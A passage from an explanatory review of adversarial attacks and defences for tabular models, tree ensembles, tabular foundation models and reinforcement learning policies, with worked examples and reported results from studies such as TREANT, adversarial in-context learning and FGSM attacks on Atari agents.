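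Transfer was much weaker on phishing addresses. The random forest remained 76.3% accurate against even the best surrogate's examples, but the direct attack reduced its accuracy to 48.3%. A failed transfer attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness, and tree ensembles are better tested with both kinds of attack.

A real attacker would also rarely have the defender's exact data. Djilani and colleagues tested how this affects attacks on the foundation models, which make predictions from a set of labelled example rows. They made adversarial examples for one copy of a model and tried them on another copy with the same or different example rows. When both copies of TabPFNv2 had the same loan applications, its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 9.2%. It fell to 32.6% when the attacker used other applications from the same dataset, and to 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of the defender's rows.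 On the hospital data, these differences in example rows mattered much less, with corresponding accuracies of 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%.

Trees can also be good surrogates. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) attacked large language models that classify network traffic, using examples made for XGBoost, a neural network and logistic regression. Across eight combinations of language model and dataset, examples made for XGBoost succeeded 50.1% of the time on average, and those made for logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time. Success depended more on the target and its data than on the surrogate. The three surrogates' success rates ranged from 47.8% to 56.6% on one dataset and from 28.7% to 39.6% on another.

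## Can tabular models and tree ensembles be made robust?

Adversarial training can use any attack fast enough to run throughout training, even one that doesn't rely on gradients. The greedy attack on tree ensembles is fast enough, and Kantchelian and colleagues used it to harden the boosted trees they had found very easy to fool on handwritten 2s and 6s.

### Adversarial boosting

Boosting builds an ensemble one tree at a time, and each new tree reduces the errors of the trees before it. Adversarial boosting adds an attack to every round:

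1. Attack the current ensemble with each of the 11,876 training images. The attack may change up to 28 pixels by any amount, and it pushes the score as far as it can towards the wrong digit.
2. Add the altered images to the original ones, with their correct labels.
3. Fit the next tree to this doubled training set, then start again with fresh attacks.

The ensemble was trained on more than 11 million adversarial examples over 1,000 rounds. The budget of 28 pixels is the length of the image's diagonal, and Kantchelian and colleagues judged it too small to make a 2 look like a 6.

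The hardened model lost no accuracy on clean digits. It misclassified four of 1,990 test images (0.20%), compared with five (0.25%) for the original. But it needed trees six levels deep instead of four.

The model became harder to fool than any other in the comparison under the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels. But it became easier to fool under L1, L2 and L∞ than the original boosted trees, which were already among the most fragile models.

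The loss is better established than the gain. The exact attack had not finished on the hardened model after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues limited each search to an hour and reported the smallest change it found. A smaller change may exist, so the model may be less robust than it looks under any of the four norms.

A linear score suggests why the two kinds of robustness can conflict. Suppose pixels range from 0 to 1, and one model gives a single pixel a weight of 1 while another gives 100 pixels a weight of 0.1 each. If the pixels are independent and have the same variance, the two models' scores also have the same variance on ordinary images.

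| Attack | One weight of 1 | 100 weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change one pixel by 1 | score shifts by 1 | score shifts by 0.1 |
| Change every pixel by 0.01 | score shifts by 0.01 | score shifts by 0.1 |

Spreading the weight protects against large changes to a few pixels but exposes the model to small changes to many. Kantchelian and colleagues did not test whether this happened in their trees.

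A defender therefore has to decide what attackers can do before hardening a model. Training against attacks that are measured by the number of features they change makes sense for a malware detector if attackers add whole lines to an app's manifest. The same training could make a network detector easier to evade if intruders can slightly alter the size and timing of every packet.

### Splits that hold up under attack

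Another approach changes how the trees grow instead of adding training data. An ordinary tree learner tries every feature and threshold, scores how well each split separates the labels, and keeps the best one. The score doesn't depend on how close the training rows are to the threshold.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replaced this score with the lowest score an attacker could cause. The learner chooses the feature j and threshold t that

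maximise min S(j, t, D′),

where S is the ordinary score and the minimum is over every dataset D′ that an attacker could produce by moving each training row by up to ε in each feature. Only rows within ε of the threshold can cross it, and Chen and colleagues call these rows the ambiguity set.

Suppose a lender has records of six past borrowers, with two columns each scaled from 0 to 1, and an attacker can change a record by at most ε = 0.1.

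| Borrower | Income | Savings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | defaulted |
| B | 0.20 | 0.44 | defaulted |
| C | 0.80 | 0.46 | defaulted |
| D | 0.70 | 0.54 | repaid |
| E | 0.80 | 0.56 | repaid |
| F | 0.90 | 0.70 | repaid |

A split on savings at 0.50 classifies all six correctly. But B, C, D and E are within 0.1 of the threshold, so an attacker can push all four across it and leave only two correct. A split on income at 0.45 gets C wrong, but nobody is within 0.1 of that threshold, so the other five stay correct under attack. An ordinary learner would split on savings, while a robust learner would split on income, even though that makes one mistake on clean data.

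An attacker can put each of the four ambiguous borrowers on either side of the savings threshold, which gives 2⁴ = 16 arrangements. With 100 ambiguous borrowers there would be about 10³⁰ arrangements, so Chen and colleagues approximate the minimum instead of checking them all.

They built robust XGBoost models of 200 trees, trained with ε = 0.3, for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They attacked the models directly with the exact method and with a method that uses only the predicted labels. Changes that looked like faint noise fooled the ordinary models, but fooling the robust ones took much larger changes. A faint 8 is visible in one altered digit, so the perturbation had begun to change what the image shows.

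*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced a related method, GROOT. It scores splits by their worst-case Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels are on each side. A setting, ρ, lets the defender trade accuracy on ordinary inputs for robustness without slowing training.

### TREANT

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) identified two weaknesses in Chen and colleagues' method. Its approximation checks only four arrangements of the ambiguous rows, though another may do more harm: no row crosses, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides. The method also chooses each split separately, although an attacker sees the finished tree and can adapt to it.

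TREANT, their alternative, describes the attacker by a list of rules and a budget. Each rule names a feature, the values it applies to, the permitted change and how much of the budget that change uses. In a table of census records, for example, adding up to $2,000 to a person's capital gains uses 50 units, and lowering the stated level of education by one step uses 20. With a budget of 120 units, the attacker can apply the first rule twice and the second once.

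Rules that each change a single feature can cover categorical features and features that can change in only one direction, both of which a norm handles badly. But they cannot keep related features consistent, such as by updating a loan's payment when its term changes.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate TREANT with seven training rows whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The loss is the sum of squared errors. The first split sends −2, −1 and 0 to the left and the four 2s to the right. An ordinary learner predicts the average on each side, −1 and 2, for a loss of 2. But the attacker can push the row with target 0 to the right, where the prediction is 2, and this raises the loss to 5.

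TREANT chooses the two predictions that minimise the loss after the attacker's best move. In this example they are −1.5 and 1.6, which reduces the loss under attack to 3.7. The calculation is fast because TREANT finds the worse side for each ambiguous row separately, instead of listing every arrangement of those rows.

The next split divides the right-hand group on a feature that the attacker cannot change. This puts the 0 with one of the 2s, and their average is 1. The attacker now does more damage by leaving the 0 on the left, where its squared error is 2.25 instead of 1. The extra split therefore raises the loss under attack to 3.75.

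TREANT prevents this by requiring the attacker's earlier move to remain at least as damaging as any alternative, a requirement Calzavara and colleagues call attack invariance. It changes the new prediction from 1 to 1.5, so the example with label 0 has a squared error of 2.25 on either side of the split. The total loss under attack falls to 3.0.

They compared random forests of TREANT trees with adversarial boosting and with the robust trees of Chen and colleagues. The table gives accuracy under attack at the largest budget for each dataset, and every model was trained for that budget. The second column shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common label, which no attack can reduce.

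| Data | Always the common label | Adversarial boosting | Robust trees | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 75% | 78.8% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| Wine quality | 63% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 72.8% |
| Credit-card default | 78% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 80.9% |

The attack was adapted to each finished ensemble and tried all the useful combinations of rules, so the results do not depend on an incomplete search. Only TREANT beat the constant prediction on all three datasets, and its lead on credit-card default was just three percentage points. Calzavara and colleagues report that TREANT slightly reduced performance on clean data.

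TREANT's advantage depended on a strong attacker. With the smallest attack budget on the census data, TREANT and adversarial boosting were both 85.0% accurate. Calzavara and colleagues describe the robust trees as consistently worse than adversarial boosting, but with a budget of 60 on the same data, the robust trees were more accurate, at 81.0% compared with 78.3%. The test also may not suit the robust trees, because Chen and colleagues designed them for changes of up to ε in either direction, while the test's rules mostly allow changes in one direction and each change uses up part of the attacker's budget.

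TREANT is also slow to train. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) attributes this to the iterative solver that TREANT uses for each split.

### What verification proves

Verification proves that no attack within a budget can succeed on a given row. The exact attack can do this, because it either finds a row within the budget that gets a different label or proves that none exists. The proof does not show that the original label is right or that other rows are safe.

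A verifier can also run out of time, and then the robust accuracy is known only within a range. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test rows correctly. If the verifier proves 700 of those 900 safe, finds adversarial examples for 150 and runs out of time on 50, the robust accuracy is between 70% and 75%.

A single tree is as easy to verify as to attack, because the verifier only has to check the leaves the attacker can reach. With several trees, the attacker may not be able to reach the most damaging leaf of every tree with the same input.

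Suppose an applicant's annual income is $42,000 and the attacker can raise or lower it by up to $5,000. One tree gives a score of −0.5 for incomes below $40,000 and +0.6 otherwise. The other gives −0.4 for incomes of $45,000 or more and +0.7 otherwise. The lender adds the two scores and approves the applicant if the total is positive.

| Income | First tree | Second tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
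| $37,000 to just under $40,000 | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| $40,000 to just under $45,000 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| $45,000 to $47,000 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The decision is robust because the total stays positive over the whole range. Adding up each tree's worst output gives −0.9, but that total can't occur, because it would require an income both below $40,000 and at least $45,000. Adding up the worst outputs is fast and never certifies an unsafe decision, but it can fail to certify a safe one.

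Here the verifier can simply scan the range of incomes. When paths test several features, it faces the same NP-complete search as an attacker.

Training can also aim for models whose robustness is easy to prove. Andriushchenko and Hein worked on this in 2019 for boosted trees and for stumps, which are trees with a single test. One possible way is to choose each new tree to improve the sum of each tree's worst output instead of the ordinary score. If that sum stays on the correct side of zero, it proves the prediction safe without a long search.

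Exact verification is now practical for many boosted models. Cascioli and colleagues tested XGBoost models on ten datasets with 33 to 784 features, and the slowest dataset took about 1.3 seconds per row on average. Random forests were harder, and on six of the ten datasets the method did not finish all 10,000 rows in six hours.

Veritas, a heuristic search that combines compatible leaves from different trees, took between one minute and three hours for the same forests. Its running time rose sharply when a forest for MNIST grew from 75 to 100 trees.

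Hardening a tree ensemble can make its robustness harder to measure, even when the number of trees stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues ran the exact attack on an ordinary model of 1,000 trees, it took 29 seconds per image. On the model hardened by adversarial boosting, which had the same number of trees but deeper ones, it ran for more than a day.

### Adversarial training for tabular networks

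Neural networks for tables can use the training objective of Mądry and colleagues, with the attacker's search limited to feasible rows. Djilani and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of five networks against the constrained adaptive attack (CAA) at an L2 budget of 0.5. They followed the protocol of TabularBench, a benchmark for the robustness of tabular networks.

Each cell gives the percentage classified correctly before and under attack. As before, the figures cover only the class that the researchers attacked.

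| Network | Training | LCLD (loans) | URL (phishing) | WIDS (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | ordinary | 68.1 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 10.6 | 77.5 / 60.9 |
| RLN | adversarial | 70.3 / 63.0 | 95.2 / 52.3 | 78.0 / 66.6 |
| STG | ordinary | 66.0 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 63.6 |
| STG | adversarial | 16.7 / 13.4 | 94.3 / 89.8 | 62.6 / 45.1 |
| TabNet | ordinary | 67.5 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 9.1 | 79.7 / 5.5 |
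| TabNet | adversarial | 0.0 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 91.8 | 98.4 / 58.5 |
| TabTransformer | ordinary | 70.2 / 5.6 | 93.6 / 8.3 | 75.5 / 46.0 |
| TabTransformer | adversarial | 74.5 / 69.9 | 93.9 / 52.9 | 77.3 / 65.2 |
| VIME | ordinary | 67.1 / 2.8 | 92.5 / 47.1 | 72.3 / 50.3 |
| VIME | adversarial | 65.1 / 10.2 | 93.4 / 67.8 | 72.1 / 52.3 |

Accuracy under attack rose in 12 of the 15 cases, sometimes enormously. RLN went from 0% to 63% on loans and did not become worse at recognising clean rows of the attacked class. In the other three cases, training failed. TabNet no longer recognised a single loan in the attacked class, and STG became worse on both loans and hospital records. (The paper's introduction credits the adversarially trained STG with 81.5% on loans, but its table gives 13.4%.)

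These figures don't show the full loss in clean accuracy because they cover only rows from the attacked class. A network that gave every row that class's label would score 100%, and no attack could fool it. TabNet's rise from 79.7% to 98.4% on clean hospital records may therefore mean that it now gives this label to many more patients, including some from the other class. The paper does not report these networks' clean accuracy over both classes.

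### Changing the examples instead of the weights

With a tabular foundation model, a defender can also change the context, the labelled example rows that the model uses to make predictions. Djilani and colleagues compared two defences for TabPFNv2 and TabICL. One, adversarial fine-tuning, updates the model's weights using attacked rows. The other, adversarial in-context learning (AICL), leaves the weights alone and replaces rows in the context:

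1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part, using the other four as the model's context.
3. Put the altered rows back into the context with their original, correct labels.
4. Repeat for the other parts, then divide the rows differently and start again, for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the clean row, so repeated rounds cannot move the row beyond the training budget of 0.3. The model then predicts from a context that includes altered rows with their correct labels.

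The next table gives accuracy under CAA at the larger budget of 0.5. One of the last two columns uses context altered by CAA's gradient stage alone (CAPGD), and the other uses context altered by the whole of CAA.

| Model and data | No defence | Fine-tuning with CAA | AICL with CAPGD | AICL with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 41.2% |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2% | 31.2% | 25.9% | 69.4% |
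| TabPFNv2, hospital | 30.8% | 31.1% | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 39.6% |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2% | 22.6% | 31.0% | 75.6% |
| TabICL, hospital | 30.5% | 32.2% | 50.3% | 54.7% |

Changing the context worked far better than changing the weights, for a similar amount of computation. Djilani and colleagues suggest this is because foundation models rely more on their context than on their weights for new tasks. With CAA, AICL lowered clean accuracy over both classes by 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

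The best adversarially trained network was still more robust than either foundation model on all three datasets. On loans, it scored 69.9%, compared with 41.2% for the better foundation model. But AICL improved both foundation models on every dataset, and neither collapsed as TabNet did on loans.

The choice of training attack matters as much here as for images. After AICL with CAPGD, TabPFNv2 correctly classified 94.7% of phishing addresses when attacked with CAPGD, but only 25.9% when attacked with CAA, about the same as with no defence.

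The attacker in these tests had access to the model's weights and the altered context, and computed new adversarial examples for the defended model. This is a much stricter test than reusing old examples. But CAA is a general attack, not one designed to exploit AICL, and the best results come from models hardened against CAA. CAA's evolutionary stage also ran for only 100 rounds. A longer search did much more damage to the undefended models on phishing addresses, so it may also lower the 69.4% and 75.6% in the table.

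## Do gradient perturbations disrupt reinforcement learning policies?

The hardened loan and network models each give one answer per row, whereas a reinforcement learning agent chooses one action after another. A neural network policy has usable gradients, but FGSM also needs the correct label, and nobody has labelled the right action for every frame of a video game. The agent learns only from its rewards, such as the points it scores in an episode (one full game).

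Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, avoided this problem by using the policy's preferred action as the label.

### The preferred action as a label

They attacked policies from three training algorithms. Two of these, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), train a policy that gives each possible action a probability. The attacker takes the most probable action as y, computes the loss J(θ, x, y) and applies FGSM as before. The perturbation makes the policy less likely to choose that action. Kurakin and colleagues had already used a classifier's own prediction in place of an image's true label.

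*Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies, points out that this method assumes that the attacked policy is optimal. If the policy was about to choose a poor action, the attack may push it towards a better one.

The third algorithm, deep Q-networks (DQN), needs one more step. A DQN estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. (Later rewards count for slightly less.) The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value. As the image changes, this choice stays the same until another action overtakes the first, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as with a decision tree. Unlike a tree, though, a DQN has Q-values that do respond to small changes in the image. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function:

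pₐ = exp(Qₐ) / the sum of exp(Q) over all actions.

Only the attacker uses these probabilities, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose an agent playing Pong, a simple table-tennis game, can move its paddle up, keep it still or move it down.

| Action | Q-value | Softmax probability | Slope of the loss with respect to the Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.0 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
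| Stay | 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Down | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The label is "up", and backpropagation carries the slopes in the last column back to the pixels. The loss rises fastest when the value of "up" falls and the value of "stay" rises, so a successful attack will probably make the agent stay. By the agent's estimate, staying is only 0.2 points worse than moving up. Moving down would be 3 points worse, but the loss gives the attacker little reason to aim for it. An attack on a policy can therefore change the action without doing much harm.

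### Three ways to spend the budget

Each policy takes as input the last four frames of the game in greyscale, each reduced to 84×84 pixels, which gives d = 28,224 values between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues tested a version of FGSM for each of three norms. In each version, the budget is the size, in that norm, of a perturbation that changes every value by ε. Here g denotes the gradient ∇ₓJ.

| Norm | Perturbation | Budget when ε = 0.001 |
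|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε sign(g) | 0.001 for each value |
| L2 | ε√d · g/‖g‖₂ | a length of 0.168 |
| L1 | change the values with the steepest slopes as far as possible, up to a total of εd | a total of 28.2 |

The L1 budget is enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In one Pong frame, the L1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

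Any perturbation that fits the L∞ budget also fits the L1 and L2 budgets, but the reverse is not true. If the loss were linear and pixels could take any value, the L1 attack would always do at least as well as the L2 attack, which would do at least as well as the L∞ attack.

### Four Atari games

Huang and colleagues used the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained five policies for each combination of game and algorithm, and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, produced only one policy that met this threshold. Each result is the average score over ten episodes.

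The attacks significantly lowered scores in every game and for every algorithm. In many cases, the L∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. For the same ε, the L1 attack lowered scores the most, as expected from its looser budget. DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, especially to the L∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking of the algorithms is tentative because there were so few policies for each combination of game and algorithm.

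The attack also requires unusual access. A change of 0.001 is smaller than the brightness steps of an 8-bit image, so it disappears when the image is saved. To use the perturbation as tested, an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software, after it converts the image and before the network receives it. Each frame also stays in the input for four steps, so an attacker who recomputes the perturbation for the whole input each time, as the formulas imply, would have to alter frames that the agent has already received. Someone with that much control could probably change the agent's actions directly. The result at ε = 0.001 is therefore better evidence of how fragile the policies are than of a practical threat.

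Huang and colleagues suggest that similar perturbations might work on real objects, such as paint on a road that confuses a self-driving car, but they did not test this.

### Random noise and timing

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared FGSM with random noise. They attacked an A3C agent that played Pong from 42×42-pixel greyscale frames. When they brightened each pixel by a random amount between 0 and 0.02, the agent played almost as well as before. Raising the upper limit to 0.05 severely reduced its score. FGSM succeeded with an ε of 0.001, while the harmful noise changed pixels by 0.025 on average, 25 times as much.

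This roughly matches the linear theory, which predicts that the gradient's advantage over random steps of the same size is about √n, or 42 for n = 1,764. This is only a rough check, because Kos and Song tried only a few sizes and their noise also brightened the whole image.

They then varied the timing of the attack, keeping ε at 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, was not particularly effective. The agent may have made a wrong move in those frames, but it had nine clean frames to correct it. They also tried computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and adding it to the following nine frames as well. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. An attacker can therefore skip nine tenths of the gradient computations, but still has to alter every frame.

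The last test used the agent's value function, which estimates future reward from the current frame, to choose which frames to perturb. The attack perturbed a frame only if this estimate was above 1.4, which meant the agent was close to winning a point. It altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame.

Kos and Song conclude that the value function helps an attacker choose the right moments to perturb frames. But high value estimates probably come in runs, as the ball approaches the opponent's side, so this attack may also have perturbed many frames in a row, leaving the agent less chance to correct its mistakes. Perturbing runs of the same length at random moments would separate the two effects.

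### Transfer between policies

Image classifiers fooled by the same adversarial examples have usually learned from similar images. Reinforcement learning agents gather their own training data by playing, so two agents that learn the same game may see quite different frames. It was therefore not obvious that an attacker could use one policy's gradient to fool another.

Huang and colleagues tested perturbations computed on a surrogate policy, which the attacker could train on the game itself. In the first setting, the surrogate was trained with the same algorithm as the target but from different random starting weights. In the second, it was trained with a different algorithm. The perturbations did less damage in the first setting than with full access to the target, and less still in the second. Even in the second setting, though, they significantly lowered the score in most games, especially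 with a larger ε.

The L1 attack lost the least effectiveness without full access to the policy. For most combinations of game and algorithm, it worked nearly as well through a surrogate trained with a different algorithm, possibly because a few large changes can add something any player would respond to, such as the fake ball in Pong. The right action is still the same because the real ball has not moved. But a person might also go for the fake ball, so this is a different kind of mistake from one caused by changes nobody can see.

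### One perturbation for every frame, and for other games

Kos and Song had found that a perturbation made for one frame still worked on the next nine. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether it would work on a whole episode, or even on a different game. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of an environment such as a game.)

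The agents used double DQN, a refinement of DQN. The attacks were slower than FGSM and searched for a very small change to one frame that would make the agent take a different action. Korkmaz scaled this change to a fixed L2 length and added it to every frame of another episode. Gaussian noise of the same length had little effect.

The table shows the damage on a scale where 0 is the agent's normal score and 1 is the score it would get by always taking the worst action. The first three result columns are for the elastic-net attack, which tends to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. The fourth is for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises only the L2 length of the change.

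| Game | New pattern for each frame | One pattern, same game | One pattern from another game | From another game, Carlini–Wagner | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
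| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

A pattern made for one game can disrupt agents playing another, but its effect depends heavily on how the attacker makes it. A single pattern from a different game did serious damage to all six agents when made with the elastic-net attack, but did no more damage than noise in three of the games when made with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

In four of the six games, one fixed elastic-net pattern also did more damage than a new pattern for each frame. The difference was largest in JamesBond, where the player has to jump over obstacles. The fixed pattern kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough, while new patterns pushed it towards a different action each time. In CrazyClimber, the fixed pattern left the agent stuck in a position it could have escaped with almost any other action.

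A linear policy would behave similarly. Suppose each action a has a weight vector wₐ, and the agent takes the action with the highest score wₐ·x. Adding a small multiple of one action's weight vector to the input raises that action's score by the same amount in every frame. If the other actions' vectors point in different enough directions, their scores rise less, and this action's score eventually overtakes theirs. Korkmaz proves a version of this result, and *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the shared directions as evidence that policies learn an approximately linear structure.

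Korkmaz's own explanation, which is closer to that of Ilyas and colleagues, is that different games share some of the fragile patterns that help an agent choose actions. The noise control does not establish this, because Gaussian noise changes the whole screen while the elastic-net attack concentrates its changes. A few strongly altered pixels might disturb any agent that looks for small moving objects. Adding the same changes at random positions would test this.

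### Observations made of numbers

Many controllers receive a short list of measurements instead of an image. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) noted that earlier attacks on policies had all used images, and that the large number of pixels might be what made those policies vulnerable. They attacked double DQN agents on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and observes four numbers. In mountain car, it drives an underpowered car up a hill and observes only the car's position and speed.

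They also changed the loss. In the Pong example, FGSM pushed the agent from "up" to "stay", which cost little. Pattanaik and colleagues use the worst action as the label and lower the loss −log p for that action, so the attack would push the agent towards "down". Their attack has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the observation and scale it to an L2 length of 1.
2. Try several random step lengths against the gradient, within the budget.
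3. Look up which action the agent would take after each step, and keep the step whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state.

On both tasks, this attack reduced the agents' scores more than the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues did. A simpler version, which tries random changes and keeps the most harmful one, came second, ahead of FGSM.

That result would be surprising for images, but it makes sense for so few inputs. By the √n rule, the gradient is only about twice as effective as a random direction when there are four inputs, and 1.4 times as effective when there are two. Checking which action a perturbation will cause apparently gives a larger advantage, and it takes only a handful of trials because there are few directions to explore.

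Pattanaik and colleagues also found that an agent using a radial basis function (RBF) network to estimate Q-values was more resilient than double DQN. They suggest that its estimates vary more smoothly than a ReLU network's. The RBF networks of 2014 generalised poorly, but this comparison can't show whether the RBF agent also performed worse without an attack, because it sets each agent's score without an attack to 1.

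Results for simulated robots depend on the robot and the attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) tested agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). On Hopper, a one-legged robot, an agent scored 3,168 without an attack and 2,915 with random noise. An attack that used gradients to change the action as much as possible reduced the score to 1,505. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the agent scored 4,620 without an attack, about 4,480 with random noise and about 4,469 under the same gradient attack. Another attack in the same comparison reduced the Walker2d score to 914, so the agent was less robust than the first two tests suggested.

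### LunarLander and a simulated motorway

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark, repeats these tests by attacking agents trained with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC chooses continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft using eight measurements, and in Highway, it drives among other cars using 25 measurements.

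They tried five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes at each, and averaged the score over the range. The table gives this average as a share of the unattacked agent's score. The JSMA attack changes only the most influential features, here two at a time.

| Environment | Algorithm | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
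| LunarLander | PPO | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Highway | DQN | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Highway | SAC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highway | PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The averages include results for small budgets and for no attack, so the loss at the largest budget is probably greater than the table shows. Even so, FGSM did much less damage here than the attacks on Atari agents did.

PGD was weaker than FGSM against DQN, which is unusual. The step size Mohan and colleagues chose may explain this. Each of PGD's ten steps is a tenth of the perturbation budget, so a feature can reach the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. With larger steps, PGD could have reversed direction along the way and still used the full budget.

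The PPO agent landed badly even without an attack, so its scores above 1 do not mean that it was robust. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the perturbations sometimes helped it by acting as noise. The weakness in using the preferred action as the label is that steering a poor policy away from its choice may improve it.

The PPO driver's apparent robustness on Highway is suspicious too. Its score stayed exactly the same under every attack, and when Mohan and colleagues altered its observations with filters that badly damaged the SAC driver's performance. An agent that does nearly the same thing whatever it observes would produce this result.

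### Changing one named feature

The measurements a policy observes have meanings, so an attacker may care about a particular outcome as well as the score. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, attacked DQN policies whose observations consist of whole numbers. One policy drives a taxi and observes features that include the taxi's coordinates and fuel.

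Their version of FGSM uses a whole-number ε and can change a single feature f:

new value of f = f + ε sign(slope of the loss with respect to f).

With ε = 2, a fuel level of 6 becomes 4 or 8. The result is still a whole number, but the formula does not limit it to the valid range, so the attack could report 12 units in a tank that holds at most 10.

Gross and colleagues measured the effect with model checking, which explores every state the policy can reach and computes the probability of an event. They calculated this probability first without an attack, then with the attacker changing the chosen feature in every state. To find the most harmful attack on that feature, they also let the checker choose any whole-number change up to ε in each state. This search corresponds to the exact attack on a tree ensemble.

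The next table shows how much each attack raised the probability of the event.

| Event | Feature changed | ε | Best attack on the feature | FGSM on the feature | FGSM on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives around forever with a passenger | done | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | fuel | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | obstacle's position | 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
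| Power blackout within 100 steps | non-renewable energy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Stock trader goes bankrupt | selling price | 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

FGSM was much less effective than the best attack on the same feature in all five cases. It uses only the full step in one direction, and it is designed to change the next action without regard to the event. A defender who tested the stock trader with FGSM alone would have found a risk of at most 8%, when the true risk was 81%.

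Changing every feature was sometimes less effective than changing one. The taxi can run out of fuel with a passenger on board only if it first finds and picks up the passenger, and an attack on the whole observation probably disrupts the driving too much for it to do so. General disruption works very well for causing simple failures such as a collision or a blackout.

The model checker must list every reachable state, so the method suits small environments like these. It also needs a full description of the environment, which an attacker on a real road or power grid would not have. Researchers have since applied ordinary gradient attacks to more realistic controllers. For example, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies FGSM and PGD to the measurements of an agent that regulates voltage in a power network, and also uses these attacks in training.

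### Newer tests on image-based agents

The 2017 Atari experiments used few policies, and their algorithms were only a few years old at the time. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested FGSM again as a baseline for its own attack. The table gives average scores over ten runs of Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks with a ball. The last column gives the scores when the attack uses a surrogate policy's gradient.

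| Algorithm | No attack | FGSM, white-box | FGSM, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 355.8 | 34.3 | 118.3 |
| A3C | 384.5 | 35.5 | 120.4 |
| TRPO | 415.6 | 34.6 | 128.2 |
| PPO | 426.6 | 40.6 | 130.3 |

FGSM removed 90% to 92% of the score with full access and 67% to 69% with a surrogate, which confirms that transfer weakens the attack but leaves it harmful. DQN was not noticeably more vulnerable, although a difference might appear with a smaller perturbation budget. He and colleagues also attacked agents that control simulated bodies and found that FGSM was much less effective there with a surrogate, especially on the Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker tasks.

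*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the 8-bit problem by giving PGD a budget of 1/255. It uses this PGD attack on a PPO agent playing Pong as a baseline, and reports that its own attack, which alters frames with an image generator, does more damage.

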